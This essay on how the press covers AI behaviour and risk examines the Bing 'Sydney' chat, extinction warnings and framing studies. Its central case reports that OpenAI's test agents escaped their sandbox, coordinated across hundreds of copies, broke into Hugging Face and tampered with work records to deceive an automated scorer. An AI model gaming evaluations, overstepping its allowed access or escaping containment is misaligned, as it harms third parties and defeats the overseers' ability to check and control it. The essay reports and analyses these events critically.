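In February 2023 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose spent two hours talking to the new chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. The chatbot called itself Sydney, wrote that it wanted to be alive, declared its love for him and told him he was unhappily married. His article, *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), ran on the front page. The Times also published the full transcript (Fortune, 2023), so readers could check his account against it.

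In the transcript, Roose brings up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", a hidden, darker part of the personality, and asks the chatbot to describe its own. The chatbot replies with the lines about wanting freedom and life. But Roose does not ask for the declaration of love, and the chatbot returns to it after he tries to change the subject.

A language model writes a likely continuation of the conversation so far, so a question about a dark hidden self makes an answer in that voice more likely. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) similarly compares the exchange to improvised theatre, where performers build on whatever their partner offers. "I want to be alive" is therefore very weak evidence that the program wanted anything, though it is good evidence of what the program would write after such questions.

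Roose acknowledged in the column that he had pushed the chatbot, Sydney, and that it was not sentient. Retellings gave these points less space. Townhall's *A Reporter's Conversation With Bing's New Chatbot Was So Creepy* mentioned his probing questions only in passing. Next Big Idea Club called Sydney a "diabolical home-wrecker" before saying that it wasn't sentient.

The column reported no false events, but by drawing attention to the chatbot's inner life, it obscured a simpler story about a faulty product. The chatbot had also insisted to testers that the year was 2022 and told them to change their attitude when they disagreed. A later article in Fortune (2023) reported that Sydney had rattled users before the Bing launch. A careful reporter would have asked why Microsoft released it anyway. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations, which was sensible whether or not the chatbot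 had an inner life.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI (2026) took responsibility. It had been testing its models' hacking ability on a set of problems called ExploitGym, and the models had got out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI wrote that they had done this to obtain the test's solutions.

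The basic story was true. Fortune's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that the models had hacked Hugging Face "in order to cheat on an evaluation". Deutsche Welle's headline, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), attributed the more dramatic wording to OpenAI. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, a researcher compared the agent to a student who breaks into the teacher's house to steal the answer key.

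On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote as they reasoned. An agent here means one running copy of a model with its own task. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, covered both reports. They changed the July story in several ways:

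| | Reports in July | Findings in August |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | "Two of its AI models" (Kahn and Forlini) | About 700 agents, the great majority of them copies of one unreleased model (METR) |
| Main aim | To steal the answers to the test (NPR) | To learn how the automatic scorer worked, so as to fool it (METR) |
| Discovery | OpenAI detected the attack and told Hugging Face (Kahn and Forlini) | OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, and found evidence against its own agents three days later (Forlini) |

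Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task in the test, so they did not need to steal the answers. But the instructions required them to solve each task in a particular way. The agents inferred from a research paper about ExploitGym that a scorer would read the records of their work and fail any agent that had taken a shortcut. They set out to deceive that scorer and searched Hugging Face for clues about it. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the answers they already had would have passed.

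Fortune's headline is still accurate, because the agents were trying to cheat. However, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood investigator, reports that stealing the answer key was not their main motive, although some agents did look for solutions to particular tasks. The mistake began with OpenAI, which had written on 21 July that "all evidence" pointed to a search for solutions. Reporters were accurate if they attributed that motive to OpenAI, but not if they stated it as fact.

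Dubach records in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that on 30 July, before METR reported, Hugging Face softened its wording about answer keys to say that some datasets appeared to be connected to the test. In August, Forlini told Fortune's readers that METR and Redwood disputed the common media account of the motive.

The July coverage understated the scale of the incident by referring to "two models." OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and began to divide up the work of fooling the scorer. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined in. Their written reasoning acknowledged that the attack was outside their assignment. Hundreds of agents cooperating for days in an activity they had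 described as off limits is a much bigger discovery than a single program taking a short cut.

### Sacrifice, death and other human words

The strange August findings also led to errors in coverage. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) told readers that the agents "sacrificed their own", and quoted an agent that another had asked to accept "permadeath". This language came from the agents' messages. According to METR's plainer account, some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks or crashing their own runs, because the results would help the others. This cooperation is remarkable, but the end of a program's run is not a death, and the vocabulary may come from the human writing the model was trained on.

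It is hard to describe the agents without words for goals or beliefs, and METR uses them too. Such words are reasonable shorthand when they summarise what an agent wrote and then did. "The agent believed the scorer would read its record" explains why the agent tampered with it, and an investigator can test that explanation against other records. But no record could confirm the feelings implied by "The agent was willing to die for its friends".

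Axios also wrote that the agents "tried to cover their tracks", which suggests that they were hiding from people. In the cases METR saw, the agents' reasoning about tampering was always directed at the automatic scorer. Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Axios correctly reported that tampering had affected about 7% of the records, but left out that all the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot. METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler tampering. The same techniques would also have misled a person reading the records.

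### The conditions that dropped out

The phrase "went rogue" leaves out much of what OpenAI did. The company had switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure the most its models could do, and it had asked them to pursue advanced attacks. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into in the intended way, so many agents had tasks they could not complete honestly. Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among the hardest 22%.

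Training may have contributed too. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found evidence that it had accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident. One researcher also told METR that the company had trained agents to work with other agents in some cases.

Several first-day articles did mention the reduced safeguards, usually some way below the headline. A careful reporter on 21 July would have opened with the facts that OpenAI had been testing agents with safeguards switched off, that the agents had broken into another company, and that OpenAI believed they were after test answers, though no outsider had yet checked. The reporter would also have asked when OpenAI first noticed. Kahn and Forlini quoted an AI safety researcher who called such models "ultimately uncontrollable", but one incident under unusual conditions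 is far too little evidence for that claim.

METR's report also has limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and agreed on the questions with METR. Those questions excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and OpenAI could remove confidential information. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit. Because the records were so long, the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes, and METR warns that they may have exaggerated how well the attackers coordinated or described their deceptions too charitably. The report is good evidence about motive and scale, but it can't establish how negligent OpenAI was.

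### Real findings explained away

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes readers who dismissed the Hugging Face attack as a marketing stunt, or who argued that a program without intentions is nothing to worry about. The columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and attacked a partner, and that this would be an odd way to advertise. He made the July mistake too, telling readers that the models were out "to steal the answers".

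Klonick (2026) makes a stronger version of the marketing complaint in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, accepting that the attack was real and unplanned but arguing that OpenAI described its own failure as proof of its models' power. The remedy also had a commercial side, since Hugging Face joined an OpenAI programme that gives defenders access to OpenAI's models. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* found that national media had mostly adopted the press release's framing, though it cites only two headlines.

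Klonick concludes that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". The missing safeguards and slow detection support that. But weak containment doesn't rule out capable agents, and METR's evidence of persistent, organised effort makes it hard to blame weak containment alone. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reported that security researchers thought the attack was noisy and relied on old techniques. This makes the agents seem less skilful, but doesn't affect whether they went beyond their task.

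Other sceptics got the facts wrong. The social scientist Hannes Cools told NPR that the AI had "followed specific instructions". He was right that people had decided to switch off the safeguards. But METR found that the instructions told agents to use only one specified weakness in a specified target, so they did not include breaking into another company.

ndurner, in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, complained that mainstream coverage read like science fiction. Much of it did, and so did METR's report. Resemblance to a film would have been a poor reason to disbelieve the Hugging Face story, just as it was a poor reason to believe the one about the drone.

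### How often this happens

These five cases can't show how often reporting fails, since three of them are well known partly because the coverage went wrong. The BBC and The Register reported the Facebook story correctly in the same week of 2017 as the faulty coverage. To estimate an error rate, researchers would have to pick reports about AI behaviour at random and compare each with the record of what happened.

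Some stories would drop out of such a sample because there is no record to check them against. The Times chose to publish Roose's transcript, and OpenAI chose to give METR access. If OpenAI had refused, the story of the stolen answer key might still be the accepted account.

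## Extinction warnings in the news, 2023 and 2026

In the spring of 2023 and again in September 2026, the news was full of warnings that AI could kill everyone. Because there are no records of a catastrophe that may never happen, a reporter can check only who is giving the warning, what reasons they give and whether the story repeats those reasons correctly.

### The spring of 2023

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, asked companies to pause for at least six months the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It called on governments to step in if the companies refused. The reasons it gave included propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, so only part of the letter was about AI takeover.

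Opinion pages soon carried stronger demands. In *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, Techdirt complained that respected outlets had taken up the tabloids' scaremongering. It cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay in TIME, identifying it by the words "Be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Those words come from a passage about how governments should enforce an international ban, not from the essay's title. Techdirt was right that the demands had escalated within days, but its examples from TIME and The New York Times were both opinion pieces, not reporting.

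On 1 May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton told The New York Times that he had left Google. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton wanted to speak freely about the risks and no longer believed that general AI was decades away. The same day, Hinton objected that the Times had implied he left to criticise Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. His change of mind about the technology was less dramatic than a quarrel with his employer, but more informative for readers.

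The one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023 called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of the leading AI companies. The statement gave no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, which made it easy for people with different views to sign but left reporters with little to report except who had signed.

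TIME's "THE END OF HUMANITY" cover appeared within weeks. By then, according to Freethink, the press had run a headline warning of "Evil Superhuman AI Robots" that would rise up like the Terminator. ChatGPT was about half a year old, and no AI system had done anything resembling an escape, so the 2023 coverage depended heavily on the reputations of the people giving the warnings.

### A week in September 2026

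On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, a former employer, were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. He also wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, dated the post to Monday but gave a fuller account of Coxon's argument than most. Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they kept going because they expected any rival who got there first to be less careful. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, noted that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were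 under, but not fake. Coxon also thought private companies should not make this decision alone.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI pursue the goals people intend, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

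That evening PBS News Hour opened with the story, and the presenter said the post had already drawn more than 70 million views. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), the Associated Press report, was sober. Huamani attributed each claim to Coxon and linked his warning to two announcements that summer, in which OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems.

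In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), Coxon said the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator* or other science fiction films. Critics often accuse journalists of bringing science fiction into stories about AI, but here the comparison came from the source.

Over the following days the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown in AI development. On Monday 14 September President Trump rejected calls for more oversight, PBS News reported in *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026). ABC and NBC both led their evening news with the subject that night, six days after the post on X that began the story. By then it had become a dispute between the president and some of the country's richest executives.

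### Panic in Congress, and four days to act

BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), a Reuters story, described alarm in both parties. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said Washington needed to wake up. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session on AI. According to Lichtenberg, Senator Ted Cruz, also a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence.

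Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, gave a better sense of the numbers, though the "panic" in the headline described some members much more accurately than Congress as a whole. Dozens of members had called for urgent action, mostly Democrats and a handful of Republicans. One senior Democrat said privately of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." Republican leaders showed little urgency. The House was due to sit for only four more days before the November elections, and its one planned bill on the subject was about data centres.

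Later that month, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that Republicans on Capitol Hill were dismissing the warnings as a money grab. Lichtenberg's description of the response as "bipartisan" was accurate because some members of both parties were alarmed, but readers could easily have assumed that the alarm was evenly split between the parties.

Senator Bernie Sanders was the most active. Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that Sanders had invited Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, to brief senators on 16 September. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but it has not become law.

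### How the wording changed

Coxon had described what people in the industry believe. The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) quoted only the alarming part, so the headline could be read as his own forecast. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) replaced "gambling", the word he had written, with "playing". This changes the meaning little, but a headline in quotation marks should contain the speaker's words.

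Stanciuc's paraphrase of Hubinger mattered more. Hubinger had written that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. Stanciuc wrote that the company was not on a path to finding a plan. Stanciuc had quoted the original a few lines earlier, so a careful reader could spot the difference, but someone who skimmed would have come away with a stronger statement than Hubinger made.

Reporters also described these men differently. Reuters called Hubinger a scientist, Stanciuc called him an "executive", and the columnist Philip Ball called him an engineer. Solender wrote that Coxon had quit after just four months at Anthropic, while Stanciuc wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Both are correct, since the three years cover both companies, but a reader who saw only "four months" would probably take him for a novice.

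### Why this warning reached so many more people

Lichtenberg compared the audiences for three resignations. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", reached about a million people in 48 hours. The figures cover different lengths of time.

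View counts are also easy to misread. X can count the same person more than once, and a view means only that a post appeared on a screen. Huamani wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people, and Lichtenberg referred at one point to 100 million accounts, but neither figure shows how many people read or believed the posts.

The posts differed more than Lichtenberg suggested when he called Leike's "nearly identical" to Coxon's. In the sentence Lichtenberg quoted, Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which is a criticism of a company's priorities. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, a claim anybody can understand without knowing what OpenAI does. A senior colleague who was still on the payroll also agreed with Coxon in public and supplied a number.

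Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against the industry for other reasons. Polls first showed majority opposition to data centres in February and March 2026. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents did not think building them rapidly was good, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Voters who already resented AI companies had a reason to listen when one of the companies' own researchers accused them of recklessness.

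This probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies (Nolan says more than 1,300), including founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of slowing AI development. The data-centre backlash was well under way by then, and the Hugging Face break-in was recent news. Yet the letter had far less effect than Coxon did, according to Lichtenberg. One young man's resignation is a simpler story than a petition, and luck may also explain some of the difference.

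Luck matters more when people copy one another. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran use the term "availability cascade" for a belief that spreads because people keep hearing it. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, so each mention of a danger makes it seem more plausible, which leads to further mentions. Reporters and politicians can add to this without being dishonest, because a subject everyone is discussing is news.

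A simple model of a related process, the information cascade, shows how little evidence a large crowd may have. Suppose each person has a private hunch about whether a danger is real, and each hunch has a 60% chance of being right. People announce their opinions one after another, and the first two say the danger is real. The third person has a hunch that it isn't. If the odds were even at the start, two hunches for and one against make them 3 to 2 in favour, so the third person sensibly agrees with the others. Everyone who follows is in the same position. A thousand people may then agree, but their agreement reflects only the first two hunches.

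The first two hunches will both point to danger 36% of the time if the danger is real and 16% of the time if it isn't, and the crowd looks the same in either case. Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can amplify a true warning as well as a false one, so readers can't use the size of Coxon's audience to judge whether he was right or to dismiss him. Lichtenberg offers the cascade as a possible explanation but has no measurements showing that one took place.

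### What an estimate of 10% means

Hubinger's number made p(doom) a general news story. His 10% is a personal estimate, not a measured failure rate. If an engineer tests 1,000 valves and 100 of them fail, the failure rate is 10%, and another engineer can repeat the test. Nobody can run such a test on the invention of superintelligence. Hubinger's figure means he thinks extinction within a decade is at least as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten.

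Ball objected that the number "seems plucked out of thin air, which is not how probabilities work". But personal probabilities are a normal part of statistics, and people rely on them whenever a surgeon estimates the odds for an unusual operation. They deserve trust when the person can explain the reasoning or has a good record with similar forecasts. Ball had a stronger point when he complained that nobody seemed curious how Hubinger had arrived at his figure.

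A researcher could reach such a figure by multiplying the chances of several steps. In an invented example, one researcher puts the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 50%, the chance that people then lose control of it at 40%, and the chance that this ends in extinction at 50%, which gives a total of 10%. A colleague who chose 70%, 60% and 70% would get 29%, and one who chose 30%, 20% and 30% would get less than 2%. Moderate disagreements about each step can therefore produce very different totals. A reporter who asked for the estimate at each step would learn which steps the researchers disagree about.

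Later events will do little to settle who was right. Suppose one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, and humanity is still here in 2036. The first had given survival a 90% chance and the second 99%, so the outcome favours the second by only 1.1 to 1. Researchers can test everyday predictions by collecting hundreds of a forecaster's 10% estimates and checking whether about a tenth came true, but they can't do this for extinction.

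Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explained that inside an AI company, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented. It then imagined Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is fair about the stakes, since a 10% risk would be intolerable even as a rough guess. But readers know that aviation experts work from decades of accident records, and may assume that Hubinger had similar data.

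Three invented headlines show how the same post could reach readers:

| Headline | What readers would conclude | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| "AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, scientists find" | Researchers measured the risk | One person made a judgement, and the ten-year limit has gone |
| "Anthropic scientist puts risk of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%" | One employee of an AI company holds this view | Nothing, provided the article goes on to ask for his reasons |
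| "Humanity will probably survive AI, says Anthropic scientist" | An expert is reassuring the public | He gave a minimum for the risk, and he was raising an alarm |

Lists of estimates also make the figures look comparable when they often refer to different outcomes. Axios gave Hinton's 10–20% as his estimate of extinction, while Lichtenberg described the same range as the odds of an AI-driven "catastrophe". Dario Amodei's 25% was the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. Hubinger's figure has a deadline, but the others, as Axios quoted them, do not.

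### What the researcher surveys add

Hubinger works for one company, so reporters turned to surveys to see whether other researchers agree with him. Nolan cited a 2022 survey by AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about people losing control of advanced AI. Nolan called the 10% close to Hubinger's figure.

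Hubinger's claim was considerably stronger than the typical survey answer, even though both came out at about 10%. The survey question set no ten-year limit, so a researcher who expected superintelligence in 2080 could have answered 10% and still thought the next decade quite safe. The question also covered "similarly severe" outcomes, which included a permanent loss of power that people survive.

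Survey respondents rated extinction caused by loss of control of AI as more likely than extinction caused by AI in general. That can't be right, because the first is one kind of the second. Different respondents may have answered the two questions, but the result still suggests that many gave rough impressions that depend on the wording.

The choice between median and mean also affects how alarming a survey sounds. In the larger survey of 2023, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Five researchers who answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 50% would produce almost the same result, with a median of 5% and a mean of 15.6%. A news story could describe that group as "the average researcher sees a 16% risk" or "half of researchers put the risk at 5% or less". The surveys show that serious concern extends well beyond two employees of Anthropic, but not that the concern is correct, because researchers who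 build AI have no track record of predicting extinction either.

### Marketing and distraction

Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to go public. Ball thought Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but suspected that such alarm might still work as salesmanship. In a later essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball called extinction a story that the industry itself had imposed.

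Coxon doesn't fit the marketing theory well. He gave up his Anthropic shares when he left, according to Solender, and told researchers at both companies to consider whether they should continue. The theory fits chief executives better, but Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, noted that AI stocks had fallen during the days of the warnings.

Lennard argued that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is convenient for them because it draws attention away from the harm AI already does. She found the timing suspicious because Americans of different political views were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms. Bode agreed that doomsday talk distracts the public, and counted pollution, harm to workers and big companies' automation of already broken systems among the valid concerns about AI.

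The September coverage gives this complaint some support. Huamani's report did not mention those subjects, and Nolan's dealt mainly with the companies' race, their share sales and their safety work. But a report on a resignation can't cover every effect of AI, and the same outlets ran other stories. Lichtenberg devoted much of his article to data centres and electricity prices. If his explanation is right, anger about present harms helped the extinction warning to spread, which would count against the idea that one subject simply pushes out the other. Experiments can test whether readers who see extinction stories lose interest in present harms.

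The people giving the warnings also pointed to a present harm. Marks cited AI systems that had "hacked their way out" of tests and into real companies. Such intrusions actually harm someone, so they belong on Bode's list as much as on Hubinger's.

### The ideas behind the warnings

In *They're Covering the Wrong AI Story*, Downes (2026) summarised the journalism professor Jeff Jarvis's argument that reporters should be examining the philosophy of the men who run AI companies. Jarvis used the acronym TESCREAL, introduced by the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, for seven overlapping movements that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres and Gebru argue that these movements share a vision of a vast technological future, and that people who promise utopia through AI and people who fear extinction from it often come from the same circles.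 On that view, a story that sets optimists against doomers leaves out everyone who rejects that shared vision.

The coverage supports the complaint that the press left out these movements. Huamani, Nolan and Solender mentioned none of them, and Lichtenberg referred once to "effective-altruist forums". A reader could have followed the whole week's coverage without learning that many people in AI safety share an intellectual background. Weiss-Blatt had made a similar complaint about the 2023 coverage. Some journalists did look further back. On the Media, a public radio programme about the press, took up the subject on 19 September in *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026).

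But an idea's origins don't show whether it is true. A reporter who explained effective altruism perfectly would still have to find out whether AI agents had broken into other companies, which they had. Jarvis also overstated the case. His *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us* (2026) defined doomers as people who claim that their technology could doom humankind and that they should therefore have "unfettered control" of it. Coxon left the industry and argued nearly the opposite, that companies should not decide alone. Downes largely agreed with Jarvis's September article but called it "overstated and even crude".

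The glossary does identify a real problem with terminology. After the November elections, a Politico headline used "AI doomers" to refer to the coalition that had campaigned against AI companies, while Jarvis uses the term for the heads of those companies. Some people use "safety" to mean protecting children from chatbots, and others use it to mean preventing extinction. A reporter who writes "AI safety advocates" without explaining which kind may mislead readers about what the advocates want.

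### The charge of a campaign for regulation

NewsBusters belongs to the Media Research Center, a conservative group that aims to combat what it regards as media falsehoods and to defend "Judeo-Christian values". In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, Bonilla (2026) wrote for NewsBusters that the "Elitist Media" appeared to have launched a campaign for regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. For instance, a large AI company might welcome expensive safety requirements if smaller rivals could not afford them.

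The worry about capture is reasonable, and people with very different politics share it. Bode also predicted that the warnings would lead to "protectionist" AI laws. But Bonilla's evidence for a campaign was that two networks had led with the story and treated it with alarm. That day the president publicly disagreed with the heads of major companies about whether their products endangered humanity, and almost any editor would have put that near the top of the news. Bonilla also praised CBS for letting viewers decide for themselves, so even on his account the networks were not acting together.

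### What reporters didn't ask

Most seriously, Bode accused the press of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. None of the reports by Huamani, Nolan, Solender or Axios contained that claim about awareness. Coxon had warned about what AI systems would be able to do, such as hacking computers and acquiring money and power. Bode also said that Anthropic had employed Coxon for "all of four months", but left out Coxon's time at OpenAI.

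Bode was partly right, though, when he wrote that Coxon and the others had offered no evidence. They had offered the incidents of that summer, which show that AI agents can leave a test and act against other people's interests without being asked. Those incidents support one step of the argument, but they don't show that a future system could kill everyone, or why this should happen within ten years.

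When CNN asked Coxon to explain how AI might lead to extinction, he pointed to the hacking incident. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had. As AI researchers, Coxon and Hubinger know things that outsiders don't, including how fast the models are improving and how poorly researchers can control them. But a route to extinction would probably involve weapons, disease or the collapse of food supplies, and an AI researcher has no special expertise in those subjects. A reporter could have taken the scenario to experts who do.

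Linehan complained in The Irish Times that the coverage left readers short of answers, though many journalists tried to provide them. Axios listed several routes to catastrophe, and ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press explainer, placed the week's warnings within a much older debate. Nobody could answer some questions, such as whether Hubinger's 10% was too high, but Hubinger could have explained how he reached that figure.

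## What coverage does to readers

Several critics of the September 2026 coverage said talk of extinction distracts the public from the harm AI already does. If they are right, people who read extinction stories should worry less about bias, fraud or lost jobs than people who don't. Experiments can test this by assigning stories to readers at random.

### Extinction stories and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that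 only the topic would differ between the groups that read them.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by 0.25 if one reader in four raised their rating by one point and the others didn't change theirs.

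The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The third study repeated questions from the first two.

| Rating of immediate harms | First result | Result in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Size of their impact (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

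The only fall among the six figures looks like distraction, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. They had registered 69 in advance, and three or four of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if headlines had no effect. The fall also did not recur in the third study, which was larger. Of the six figures, only the rise of 0.18 remained significant after the correction, which suggests that alarm about one danger may spread to others.

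In the third study, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. This is fairly good evidence that a few extinction headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms.

The result is weaker evidence about the critics' wider complaint. A participant can rate every danger eight out of ten, but a newspaper has only one front page, and Congress had only a few days to act in September 2026. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise counts the result against distraction in individual readers but leaves open whether extinction talk draws away funding, expertise or regulators' attention. Hoes was also careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

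The rewriting also removed the tabloid style that critics dislike most. Nobody in these experiments read a headline about evil superhuman robots.

### Hopeful and frightening versions of a story

In *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) tested two common frames on 176 American students. She made four versions of a New York Times article about gadgets that recognise emotions. The "social progress" version described better medical treatment and diet plans. In the "Pandora's box" version, insurers raised fees for customers who seemed depressed, and employers reprimanded bored staff. A third version had both sets of passages, and the fourth had only the introduction.

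The versions of the article made no detectable difference to students' fear and worry, to how safe they thought AI was, or to whether they expected it to do more harm than good. However, students who read both sides felt more hopeful and enthusiastic. Obozintsev suggests that readers find an article more believable on AI's benefits if it also acknowledges the dangers. But she ran about three dozen tests, and one or two would probably show an effect by chance. She also didn't check that students had read the article, and the frightening version was about privacy rather than machines taking control.

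Obozintsev asked students what they thought of when they heard or read about AI. Most described a threat to humanity, whichever version they had been given. Their answers included "Robot apocalypse" and "Skynet / The Terminator movies", although they had just read about gadgets that detect moods, so they must have already had these associations. The experiment can't show whether they got them from films, news or friends. Only nine of the 64 news stories Obozintsev coded from four American outlets mentioned a fictional AI, so many students may have learned about the Terminator directly from the films.

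Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a larger and more varied sample of 1,151 people in Germany. Each read a mock newspaper item of a few sentences, with the same photograph, about robots that work beside people in factories. Half of the items were favourable and half unfavourable. Readers rated the unfavourable items as far more frightening, but the two groups' opinions of the robots differed by only about 6 points out of 100 on risk, 3 on overall value and 2 on benefits.

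Even those small differences may not be framing effects in the strict sense. In one pair of items, the favourable version said robots would reduce serious injuries by 30%, and the unfavourable version said they would increase them by 30%. The two versions state opposite facts rather than presenting the same fact differently, so it was sensible for readers to think worse of robots after reading the second. Brauner and colleagues also had no group read a neutral item, so they can't tell whether good news raised opinions or bad news lowered them.

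### Human-like wording

Many critics object when reporters write that an AI system "thinks" or "decides". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such words affect how the public sees AI. Between January and May 2026, 815 people in the United States answered questions about AI, read several pages of excerpts from published articles, and then answered more questions. The researchers had edited the excerpts to create versions with and without such language. One version of a passage on large language models said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", which the other version replaced with "the mechanisms behind them". A second pair of texts covered the systems that recommend films and products.

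The wording had little or no effect. Readers of the two versions changed their minds to about the same degree on who is responsible when AI does harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, and whether it is good for society. Hou and colleagues checked that participants understood the texts, so skipped reading is unlikely to explain the result.

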